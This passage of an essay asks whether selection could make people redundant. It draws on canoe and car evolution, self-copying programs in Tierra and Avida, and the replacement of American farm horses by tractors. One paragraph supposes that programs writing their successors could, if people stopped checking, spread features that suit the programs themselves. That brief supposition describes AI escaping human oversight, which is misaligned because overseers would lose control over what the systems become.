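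The study also lacks much of the information needed to test for selection. It has no data on design features, so it can't show which features spread. It counts each model once, whether it sold a thousand copies or a million. Manufacturers may redesign a model several times without renaming it, so one name can cover different designs. The method assumes that new models derive from existing ones, but it doesn't trace which earlier models any new model came from.

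The study's closest evidence of a difference in fitness comes from a comparison made for another purpose. Hybrid and electric models worldwide had an estimated 0.253 births and 0.123 deaths per model per year. At those rates, a hundred such models would gain about 13 in a year, while a hundred ordinary American models would lose one or two. One kind of car is clearly spreading faster than the other, but the figures don't show whether buyers, governments or engineers are the cause.

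### Designers can see ahead

Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, but a boatbuilder raises the sides of a canoe because he expects waves to come over them. Many social scientists think such foresight rules out any Darwinian account of artefacts. *Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) quotes several critics, including the psychologist Nick Chater, who writes that culture has "sighted watchmakers" where biology has a blind one.

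Godfrey-Smith's account of selection allows for variation that isn't random, so foresight doesn't rule selection out. Mesoudi adds that living things have something like foresight too. Starving bacteria mutate faster, which makes them more likely to find a way to use a new food. Rats readily learn to connect sickness with a taste but not with a sound, a bias that usually leads them to the real cause. And human foresight is often poor. Thomas Edison, for example, meant his phonograph mainly for office dictation and resisted its use for music. *The cultural evolution of technology* goes further, arguing that even the essential tools of the simplest foraging societies are typically beyond what one individual could invent.

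These replies show that selection can operate among designed things. They don't show how much of the design it accounts for, and here the objection has a stronger form. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, sets it out with the Price equation, which splits any change between two generations into two parts:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more descendants. The second is the average change between parent and offspring, with fitter parents counting for more. In genetics the second term is usually close to zero, so steady improvement points to selection, but in culture the term is rarely close to zero.

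Suppose two cars travel 10 and 14 kilometres on a litre of petrol, an average of 12. If manufacturers drop the first and make two successors just like the second, the average rises to 14 entirely through selection. If each manufacturer instead keeps its car and improves it by 2 kilometres per litre, the average also rises to 14, but without selection. Someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell which had happened.

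Nettle simulated singers who learn songs from one another, and songs became simpler in three versions of the simulation. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that songs still became simpler, against the direction of selection. The three graphs look almost identical. In experiments where real people each pass a story or a made-up language to exactly one other person, nothing gets selected, yet regular and well-organised patterns often emerge within a few rounds.

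A century of better cars is not by itself evidence of selection among cars, because much of the improvement may have come from engineers redesigning them. Butler's argument can still hold, since fear of rivals drives engineers too, and competition can set the direction of design even when every line of cars survives. But where most improvement comes from redesign, predicting a technology's future depends on understanding what its designers are trying to achieve and what pressures they face, and lessons about selfishness from blind selection apply less directly.

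### Makers copy one another

Canoe builders often borrowed designs from other peoples, whereas an oak can't borrow a leaf shape from a maple. Beheim and Bell describe the great double canoe of Fiji, the *ndrua*, whose rig came from Micronesia and lets a crew sail against the wind by swapping bow and stern. Tongans and Samoans then based large canoes on the *ndrua*. People in the Society Islands hired canoe builders from the Tuamotus, and those builders imported hulls from Tahiti, in the Society Islands. As one would expect from this borrowing, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that neither the structure nor the decoration of Polynesian canoes fits a family tree.

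Such horizontal transmission makes it hard to measure fitness by counting descendants. Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's remark that something with too many parents has no parents at all. If the design of a new car draws on forty earlier cars, a film and a complaint from the sales department, it is hard to say which of these the car descends from.

One solution is to trace features instead of whole artefacts. The Micronesian rig has a fairly clear line of descent even if the canoes that carried it don't. Nettle concedes that changing the unit can help, but only when each copy has a few identifiable sources. The rig meets this condition, but the general look of a modern car probably doesn't.

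Step 1 doesn't require designs to descend in neatly separate branches, as in a family tree. Borrowing even helps some features to spread more than others, because a good feature can spread without the line that invented it driving out the rest. But borrowing also means that a manufacturer whose cars lack a popular feature can add it next year and survive, whereas the slower depositor in Hardin's picture of competition is doomed because he can't change his interest rate.

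### Selection without reproduction

Canoes and cars don't have offspring, which Lewontin's third condition seems to require. Butler's scholar answered that clover also needs help to reproduce, from bees, and some philosophers of culture similarly hold that artefacts reproduce with our help. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes arrowheads as a population that people replicate by making, using and maintaining them.

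A more radical reply is that selection does not need reproduction. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) replace heredity with what they call memory, meaning that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason. One source of memory is the resemblance of offspring to their parents. Another is niche construction, in which living things make lasting changes to their surroundings, as beavers do when they build a dam.

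Their computer simulation contains two types of unit, A and B, which never copy themselves. The surroundings produce them at random, as pores in rock on the sea floor might produce molecules, and the program regularly wipes out every unit. But some units leave a lasting mark on their surroundings that makes their own type more likely to appear. In one run, the surroundings were at first twice as likely to produce B as A, but only A left marks. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B left marks half as strong as A's and resources were limited, A needed more than a dozen extinctions to reach the same share.

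Leaving marks did not always make a type dominant. When B units lasted twice as long as A units, and A's marks were twice as strong as B's, the two types settled at similar numbers. The last set of runs used a hundred separate places, only one of which produced A at first. B again lasted longer, but it left no marks. At each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring place instead of vanishing. After 20 extinctions A was more common overall, and after 35 it had almost completely replaced B.

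Papale and colleagues argue that A units do not reproduce, even indirectly, because no particular A is the parent of any later A. All the A units contribute to a shared environment, which then produces more of them.

Something similar could happen with cars. If every petrol car in a country vanished overnight, the filling stations, factory tools and mechanics' skills would remain, and most of the replacements would probably run on petrol. The old cars would have made new petrol cars more likely, even though no new car descended from a particular old one. Papale and colleagues suggest that social institutions and corporations might also evolve without reproduction, although their main interest is the origin of life.

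The simulation therefore undermines the argument that artefacts can't undergo selection because they can't breed. It gives no evidence that any real population of artefacts works this way, because the authors wrote the helpful marks into the program. It also starts with two types and never adds a third, so it can show one existing design replacing another but not a canoe design gradually improving. The authors say that showing this would take more modelling. Nettle would probably resist this approach. He wants to keep "Darwinian" for cases with countable lines of descent, where selection accounts for much of the design, and he warns that one can always stretch the definition to cover a favourite example. For the question of redundancy, the label matters less than the mechanism by which things can become common, which is changing what gets made next.

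### Who did the choosing

In both histories, designs were passed on only through people. A canoe design reached another island only if its crew survived to build again or somebody thought it worth copying. A car stayed in production only while its manufacturer expected enough people to buy it. The designs that spread were those that served the people choosing them, or that those people were at least willing to buy. Such designs could still harm others, as a good war canoe harmed the people on the next island. But no canoe design could spread by doing without a crew, and almost every car on sale in 2014 needed a driver, so neither history supports step 3.

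People decided what to build next after seeing which canoes floated and which cars sold. A program that recommends products, or writes part of the code for its successor, makes some of that decision itself. People may still set its aims and check its work, in which case programs would still be copied for being useful to people. If people stop checking, a feature could spread because it suits the programs that do the choosing, much as type A spread by altering its surroundings. Canoes and cars can't show what would evolve then, because people always chose which ones to build.

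## Self-copying programs in sealed computer worlds

Programs that copy themselves can show what selection does when nobody chooses which ones survive. Since around 1990, researchers in a field called artificial life have put such programs into a closed-off part of a computer's memory and watched which ones spread.

### How Tierra works

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra (Spanish for "earth"), at the University of Delaware. The programs Dyson and his daughter watched on tape were Tierra's. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains why he avoided the machine code of a real computer. Evolving programs might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. Ordinary machine code also might not evolve at all, because almost any random change breaks it. He therefore wrote software that imitates a computer with its own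 machine language. The real computer treats the programs inside only as data, like a text file, and they can't run anywhere else.

Tierra's language has just 32 instructions. In most machine languages, a jump to another part of a program uses a numbered address. In Tierra, a program marks places in its code with short patterns, and a jump leads to the nearest matching pattern.

Each run starts with a single program, the ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

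1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of free memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying code, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the copy, which then runs on a simulated processor of its own.

The first copy takes 839 steps. Tierra makes copying slightly unreliable by flipping a random bit once in every 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions. It also occasionally flips bits elsewhere in memory, so even a program that never makes a bad copy eventually breaks.

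The programs compete for memory, which holds about 60,000 instructions, and for processor time, which Tierra gives to each program in turn in small slices. Once memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. These rules contain no definition of a good program. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably leave more copies, as the faster RNA molecules did in Spiegelman's mixture.

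### Parasites, hosts and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces one of them to a single flipped bit. The pattern marking the start of the ancestor's copying code differs by one bit from the pattern marking the end of the whole program. If that bit flips so that the two patterns match, the program measures itself only up to the start of the copying code, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those.

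The offspring therefore has no copying code and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs read and run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program tries to jump to the copying code it lacks, the search for the matching pattern continues into neighbouring programs. If an ancestor is close enough, the short program acts as a parasite, running the ancestor's copying code to copy itself.

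The parasite harms its host indirectly, by taking up memory. It multiplies faster because it has fewer instructions to copy. It can't take over completely, though, because a parasite with no host nearby makes errors and soon reaches the front of the reaper's queue. Hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray put the parasite between two of them, it made a few copies and died out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite overcame the resistance, although fourteen other programs of that length could not.

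Another program, also 80 instructions long, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of what to copy, so the parasite's processor copied the program from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Close relatives now filled memory, and programs of 61 instructions spread. These could copy themselves only beside others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour's code to pass control back to it. Cheats of 27 instructions then settled between the neighbours and captured control as it passed.

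Other lineages kept their own copying code and got shorter. The shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, quotes Ray as saying he "had no idea" that Tierra would produce so many types.

### Avida pays for logic

Avida is a similar world, begun in 1993, in which experimenters can reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* calls it the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how selection could produce an ability that needs many parts working together.

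Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do no logic. Performing any of nine logic functions made a program run faster. The easiest doubled its speed and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position where they agree. The language has only one built-in logic operation, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest version the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

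EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although more different programs arose in these populations on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was essential. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations in which one or two simpler functions went unrewarded.

The route to EQU was often indirect. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 changes along the winning line of descent, 18 of them harmful. The change just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. But EQU depended on that change, because when the researchers undid it in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer do so.

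The experimenters didn't pick individual programs in Avida, but they decided in advance which abilities to reward, so Avida is closer to directed selection than Tierra is. Ray had argued that "artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection", because programs under artificial selection can't find their own ways to succeed. The comparison only partly supports him. Tierra's programs found tricks that he hadn't imagined, but all these tricks concerned copying, and nothing in Tierra rewarded logic.

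### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. Its simulated world held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

The computer repeatedly paired programs at random. It joined each pair into one string, ran it as a program, cut it in half again and returned both halves to memory. Some instructions copy a byte from one place on the string to another, so programs could rewrite themselves and their partners. The experimenters set no goal and gave no rewards. They called each round of pairings an epoch.

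Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. This happened almost immediately in a few runs, but took thousands of epochs in others. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had been taken over after 128 epochs, so the takeovers seldom came from a self-copier among the original random strings. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation.

A self-copier that doubled every epoch would grow from one copy to half the population in only 16 epochs. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a working self-copier in a random population, it took over in only 22% of runs. Half the time, a lone self-copier is the second string in its pair, and its partner's code may wreck it before it has copied itself.

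Whether self-copiers appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they appeared in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. With the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, several generations of self-copiers replaced one another. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by accident. Self-copiers spread easily in SUBLEQ once planted, so selection can occur there if a self-copier already exists.

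The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, casts doubt on this. The earlier work could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. *BFF* used a test that detects one as soon as it appears, and counted how many programs each method went through before finding one.

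| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random strings | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful number made more common | 94,000 |

Letting programs rewrite one another works better than trying completely random strings, but much worse than trying random strings with a better mix of bytes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the last two mixes depend on people knowing which bytes are useful. Still, it shows that letting programs rewrite one another wasn't especially powerful. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search.

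Knierim and colleagues found that a self-copier can appear when each program changes by itself, but it can spread only if programs interact. When the team let programs interact but limited how far they could build new strings out of copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but failed to take over. Spreading is the important stage for step 2 of the argument about redundancy. The first self-copier can come from an accident or a programmer, and selection begins once it can fill other programs' space with copies of itself.

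### Exploitation without a purpose

Tierra's parasites had no aims, and Ray hadn't tried to produce them. They spread simply because a shorter program that could use its neighbour's code left more copies than a longer one that used its own. The evidence for this is very strong, because the experimenter can read every instruction and trace the parasite back to the flipped bit that produced it.

But the form of exploitation depended on the rules. Ray let programs run one another's code but not overwrite it, so parasites evolved that ran their hosts' code and left it intact. In the 2024 experiments, programs could overwrite their partners, and each new copy of a self-copier destroyed whatever it overwrote. Whoever writes the rules can therefore prevent some kinds of exploitation, but foreseeing all of them is harder, as Ray's surprise suggests.

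Exploitation also didn't always end in elimination. Ray started one world with self-copiers of twenty different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, sixteen lengths survived, including the parasite's. Competition between independent programs was sometimes deadlier. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle, but one of 93 instructions died out after competing with the 79-instruction program for about 6 million steps, roughly as Hardin's rule predicts.

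According to step 3, those who do without people compete better. But in Tierra, programs often gained by giving up their independence. The parasite had lost the code it needed to reproduce, and the social programs couldn't copy themselves without neighbours. If this carries over, blind selection can just as well favour machines that depend on human labour and electricity as machines that can do without people. Dependence is limited, though, because a parasite that crowds out its hosts can't reproduce.

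### Gould's drunkard

Tierra's programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22, which counts against the idea that evolution tends towards intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent years arguing against that idea. He wrote in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* that the history of life is not necessarily progressive and is certainly not predictable, and in *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001) that much of evolution leads to simpler bodies.

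*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* summarises Gould's explanation of why complicated creatures exist at all, in order to criticise it. He argued that life began about as simple as it could be. In his view, it could not become much simpler, so random change was bound to produce some complicated creatures, though bacteria remained the typical form of life.

He compared this to a drunk staggering beside the wall of a pub. Suppose the drunk starts at the wall and each step is equally likely to go towards it or away from it, except that a step into the wall leaves him where he is. After 100 steps he will be seven or eight steps from the wall on average, and after 10,000 steps about 79. His average distance from the wall keeps growing although he has no tendency to move away from it, and the most likely place to find him is still beside the wall.

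Avida offers a direct test. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) started with programs that could perform only the simplest logic function. A program needed at least one function to obtain resources, but harder functions earned nothing extra. Complexity still increased, but slowly and not very far, as Gould would have expected, and none of the 50 populations evolved EQU.

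The researchers then added parasites to 50 more populations, and EQU evolved in 17 of them. A parasite could infect any host that shared one of its functions, and it took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could escape by switching to a function that no parasite had. Returning to an old function soon stopped working, because parasites came to perform four or five functions each and could still infect earlier types of host. The functions that hosts hadn't yet used were mostly the harder ones. Another version of the experiment kept only one new mutant at each round, which removed most of the advantage of being able to infect earlier types of host. In that version, complexity rose no further than it did without parasites.

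So exploitation can push complexity upwards where a random walk would barely raise it. This limits Gould's argument, but he could accept that some conditions favour complexity and still deny that evolution in general does.

Tierra's shrinking programs also support Gould less than they seem to. Ray notes that time slices of a fixed size favour short programs. When he removed that bias by making the slices proportional to length, programs stayed at 80 to 89 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800. When the slices favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Length is a poor guide to complexity in any case. One descendant of 36 instructions had evolved a cleverer copying loop than the ancestor's, using a trick that human programmers also use. It copied three instructions before checking whether it had finished,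 which took 18 steps where the ancestor needed 30.

Gould's argument is about what is typical, but a forecast about displacement may depend on an exception. If one line of machines became very capable while nearly all others stayed simple, that line could matter enormously and still hardly change the average. Displacement also doesn't require a clever rival. The 27-instruction cheats, for example, invaded a community of programs more than twice their length.

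### Why the novelty runs out

Ray hoped to bring Tierra to the threshold of something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and then let diversity increase unaided, but this hasn't happened. When selection favored short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a limit of 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others, and stayed there however long the run continued. The communities whose programs jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions had periods of upheaval, but Ray never saw them settle at sizes much outside that range.

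Later systems have not clearly done better. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, counts continual novelty among the requirements for full life and concludes that no virtual system yet meets all of them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that it is still an open question how much complexity can arise by itself.

One explanation is that these worlds are tiny. All the programs in the 2024 experiments would fit into about 8 megabytes, whereas evolution on earth had oceans and billions of years. Ray inferred that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity", because the kind of instructions he used can carry out any computation. But this shows only that complex programs are possible, not that selection will reach them.

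The Avida results suggest that simply making the world bigger would help little. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and the populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 2 × 10^7 each. A world a trillion times bigger would produce about 2 × 10^19, still a tiny fraction of the total. Many different programs perform EQU, so a big enough world might produce one by chance. But when simpler functions were rewarded too, nearly half the populations evolved EQU without any enlargement.

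This suggests that the surroundings matter more than the size. Stepney ties continual novelty to an open environment that keeps changing, partly because its other inhabitants are adapting too. In Tierra, only the other programs change. Zaman and colleagues found that hosts became more complex when they evolved together with parasites than when the parasites were frozen or replayed their changes from an earlier run. But the experimenters still set a ceiling, because EQU was the hardest function available. Knierim and colleagues suggest that recombination may also be missing. They think living things gain a lot by recombining genes, and nobody has yet found a good equivalent for programs.

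In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (October 2026), Jain, Reimers and Nichele gave each cell of a grid its own neural network with 44 adjustable numbers. The networks had no goal and spread by copying themselves, with random changes, into neighbouring cells. The population sustained itself in 20 of 24 long runs, but settings that made the cells' visible states more varied made the networks less varied, and vice versa. Whether larger networks would avoid this trade-off is untested, and even a varied population might not keep inventing things.

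None of these experiments ran the same rules in both a small world and a vastly larger one for long enough to distinguish between the two explanations. If the surroundings are the cause, Tierra's plateaus give little reason to expect that programs outside a sealed world would plateau too, including the ecosystem of self-copying AI that some researchers now compare with Tierra. Those programs would share their environment with people, who keep changing it.

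## Horses in the United States after the engine

Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses are to us, and he thought this would be a fairly comfortable position. The number of horses in America was growing every decade then, and it kept growing until the First World War. Over the next forty years engines took over nearly all their work, and the horse became the standard example of a creature that machines made redundant. The example is well documented because government statisticians counted horses and agricultural colleges recorded what they ate.

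### Which work went first

USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, a set of tables from the farm census, gives the number of horses and mules on American farms:

| Year | Millions |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 |
| 1910 | 24.1 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 3.0 |

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), a history of the American tractor, puts the peak number of draft animals on farms at 26.7 million in 1918, between two censuses. Farms then lost roughly five or six million animals a decade, which was a quarter of the total in the 1920s and more than half in the 1950s.

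Horse numbers fell first in cities and other places off the farm, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925. On farms, tractors took over ploughing before other jobs. Ploughing needed so much power that farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for that, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Early tractors were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, but one that could do this went on sale in the mid-1920s. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and a smaller 1934 model suited farms that had only one horse or mule.

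For a long time horses and tractors worked side by side. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Yet Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses for anything by the early 1940s. A survey described in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that about a third of farms still worked a horse or mule in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year. The animals mostly pulled light implements such as planters.

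### When a horse is worth its feed

A farmer who cares only about money keeps a horse as long as its work adds more to the farm's income than its upkeep costs. Most of the upkeep is feed. *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921) found that feed made up 72% of the cost of keeping a work horse in one Illinois county between 1913 and 1918. The horses worked about 928 hours a year, or two and a half hours a day on average, but they ate every day. A grown farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and in 1915 horses and mules across the country ate the produce of 93 million acres.

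Accounts that farmers in Potter County, South Dakota, kept in 1930 allow a rough comparison of the costs of horses and tractors. *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota* (Hampson and Christophersen, 1932) reports that a small tractor worked 62 ten-hour days a year and cost about $497 in fuel, repairs, interest, depreciation and taxes. A horse cost $12.20 a year before feed, and feed for six horses was worth about $200, so a team of six cost about $273. Neither figure includes housing, and the figure for horses also excludes the work of feeding and cleaning them.

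In ten hours the tractor ploughed 11.5 acres and the six horses ploughed 6.5. A day of heavy work with the tractor cost $8.16, plus $2.50 for a driver, or 93 cents an acre. The horses' cost per acre depended on how many days they worked in a year, because their yearly upkeep was spread over those days. Ploughing with them cost $1.06 an acre if they worked 62 days and 84 cents if they worked 93 days, which was about the Illinois average. The costs were therefore close for a farmer choosing between the two for the first time.

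The decision was much easier for a farmer who already owned a tractor that was idle on some days. An extra day's ploughing then cost only fuel, repairs and the driver's wage, or about 62 cents an acre. Ploughing with horses cost 38 cents an acre in wages, so each acre they ploughed saved 24 cents. To cover their $273, the horses would have had to plough about 1,140 acres a year, which would have taken 175 days. Farms in the study with one tractor averaged 408 acres of crops. They still kept four work horses on average, presumably for the jobs that tractors did badly, and each improvement to the tractor removed some of those jobs.

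As tractors spread, farms needed less hay, and its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not save the horse. Readers raised the fall in feed prices in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay about horses and the future of human work. The essay's author replied that other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, had probably not fallen in the same way. The Potter County figures fit that answer, since even with free feed the team would have had to plough about 305 acres a year to cover its remaining costs. Another commenter suggested that horses had become less productive off the farm, because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse.

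### Nobody aimed at fewer horses

Farmers wanted to get the ploughing done in time, and manufacturers wanted to sell tractors. Some of the tractor's supporters presented it as a kindness to horses. The essay on horse employment quotes a call in a 1915 farming magazine to keep the horse but take "the heavy burdens from his shoulder".

Horse numbers fell largely because breeders bred fewer colts. When a grown horse costs less to buy than to raise, a farmer who needs one does better to buy it. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of the purchase price to the cost of raising a horse reduced the share of colts among horses by 7 to 9%. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule colts needed each year to keep numbers steady. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

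Anyone who counted horses would have noticed the shift to engines late. In 1930 animals still supplied 60% of the pulling power on American farms. But from the mid-1920s on, they made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers bought or raised each year, except in the worst years of the Depression.

Slaughter at first accounted for only a small part of the decline in farm horses and mules. Federally inspected plants killed 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, although this share had reached 49% by 1956. Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection after buying a tractor.

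Falling horse prices also slowed the decline. Allowing for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, which made horses more attractive to farmers who hadn't yet bought a tractor. Tractor dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. Horses became cheaper there before many tractors arrived, so tractors spread more slowly.

This was market selection, and it is a real example of steps 3 and 4 of the argument for displacement, with horses in the place of people. Step 3 is that those who do without people compete better, and there is evidence that farms with tractors expanded. In one study of the Dakotas, 44% of farmers who bought a tractor then took on more land, 139 acres on average. But causation ran both ways, since larger farms were also more likely to buy tractors. Step 4 is that those whom nobody needs lose income, power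 or resources. The cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

Horses did not die out. A government survey in 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States. More than 3.2 million of them were on farms, which was more than farms had in 1960. People kept almost all of the animals for recreation. Their upkeep now depends on people who like horses and can afford them, rather than on the animals' productivity.

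### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming before tractors replaced them. He gave his reason in a 1982 passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, and would do simple mental tasks first and harder ones later.

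He also used horses to show how a common statistic can mislead. Economists usually measure the productivity of labour as output per worker. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) applied the same measure to farm horses. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per horse rose steadily, even though the animals were becoming less worth keeping. Between 1920 and 1960, the area harvested each year hardly changed while the number of horses and mules fell by nearly nine-tenths, so acres harvested per animal rose about eightfold. Rising output per worker likewise does not prove that an industry needs its workers more.

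His forecast has not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but according to the essay on horse employment, it has mostly stayed far below that since. Typical wages have not fallen after inflation either, though in 2025 they were not much above their 1979 level.

But forecasts about horses had also failed for a long time before one came true. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service predicted "annihilation". He was right about his own trade. Within three years of the railway's arrival, the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one. But the railway also brought far more goods and passengers to its stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, so the forecasts still looked wrong in 1900. They came true when engines, which had replaced horses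 at single tasks, eventually became able to do almost everything a horse did.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has this advantage in a task if he gives up less other work to do it than a machine would, even if the machine is better at everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that most workers would therefore still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy.

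The essay tests this on an imaginary farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose the farm has three acres to plough each day, and the farmer can sell any spare hauling. If the tractor works alone, it ploughs for three-fifths of the day and then does 20 ton-miles of hauling. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time for 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, which is worth $1 if hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile. The farmer will keep the horse if its upkeep is 80 cents a day, but not if it is $1.20. If cheap tractors push the price of hauling down to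 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents a day, which is less than either upkeep figure, so the farmer will not keep it even though it still has its comparative advantage.

The same holds for a clerk. Suppose that in an hour a program can check 1,000 invoices or answer 200 calls, and a clerk can check 10 invoices or answer 8 calls. The clerk has a comparative advantage in answering calls, because the program gives up five invoices for each call it answers and the clerk gives up only one and a quarter. By answering 8 calls, the clerk frees the program to check 40 more invoices. If checking an invoice is worth two cents, the employer gains by hiring the clerk at any wage below 80 cents an hour. There are gains from trade, as the theory predicts, but a wage that low is not enough for the clerk to live on.

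Comparative advantage implies that people would still have something useful to do, but it doesn't set a lower limit on their wages. Forecasting wages requires other assumptions, such as those about scarce land and energy, on which Epoch AI's long-run case and Restrepo's model differ.

The author of the essay on horses describes a further way for wages to fall. Some output comes from people working with equipment, and the rest from machines working alone. Investors put their money where it earns most. As machines working alone improve, investors spend less on equipment for people, who then produce less. If two-thirds of the income from work done with equipment goes to the workers, it follows that:

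yearly growth of wages = 1.5 × (growth in productivity of people with equipment − ⅓ × growth in productivity of machines alone)

If machines working alone become 10% more productive each year, people working with equipment have to become about 3.3% more productive each year to keep their wages steady. If they improve by 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years. The author calls this a toy model. It assumes that machines can make everything people make, so we can't use it to predict whether that will happen. But it gives us reason to watch whether technology for workers improves fast enough to keep up with technology that replaces them.

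All three models are mainly about whether production needs people. People could also become redundant in the sense of losing the resources they live on, but a wage below subsistence would cause this only if they had no other income.

### What people have that horses lacked

Horses once ate the crops from more than a quarter of American cropland, but they owned none of it, so their owners could withdraw the feed as soon as it had a better use. Unlike a horse, a person with a house and some shares keeps them after losing a job, and might gain if machines made the shares more valuable. But this protects people only in proportion to what they own, and many people own little besides their ability to work.

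Another difference is that people, unlike horses, are customers, but this gives them little protection beyond what their income already provides. People without an income can't buy much, however many of them there are. Firms do need buyers, but they can sell to each other and to the people who own the machines.

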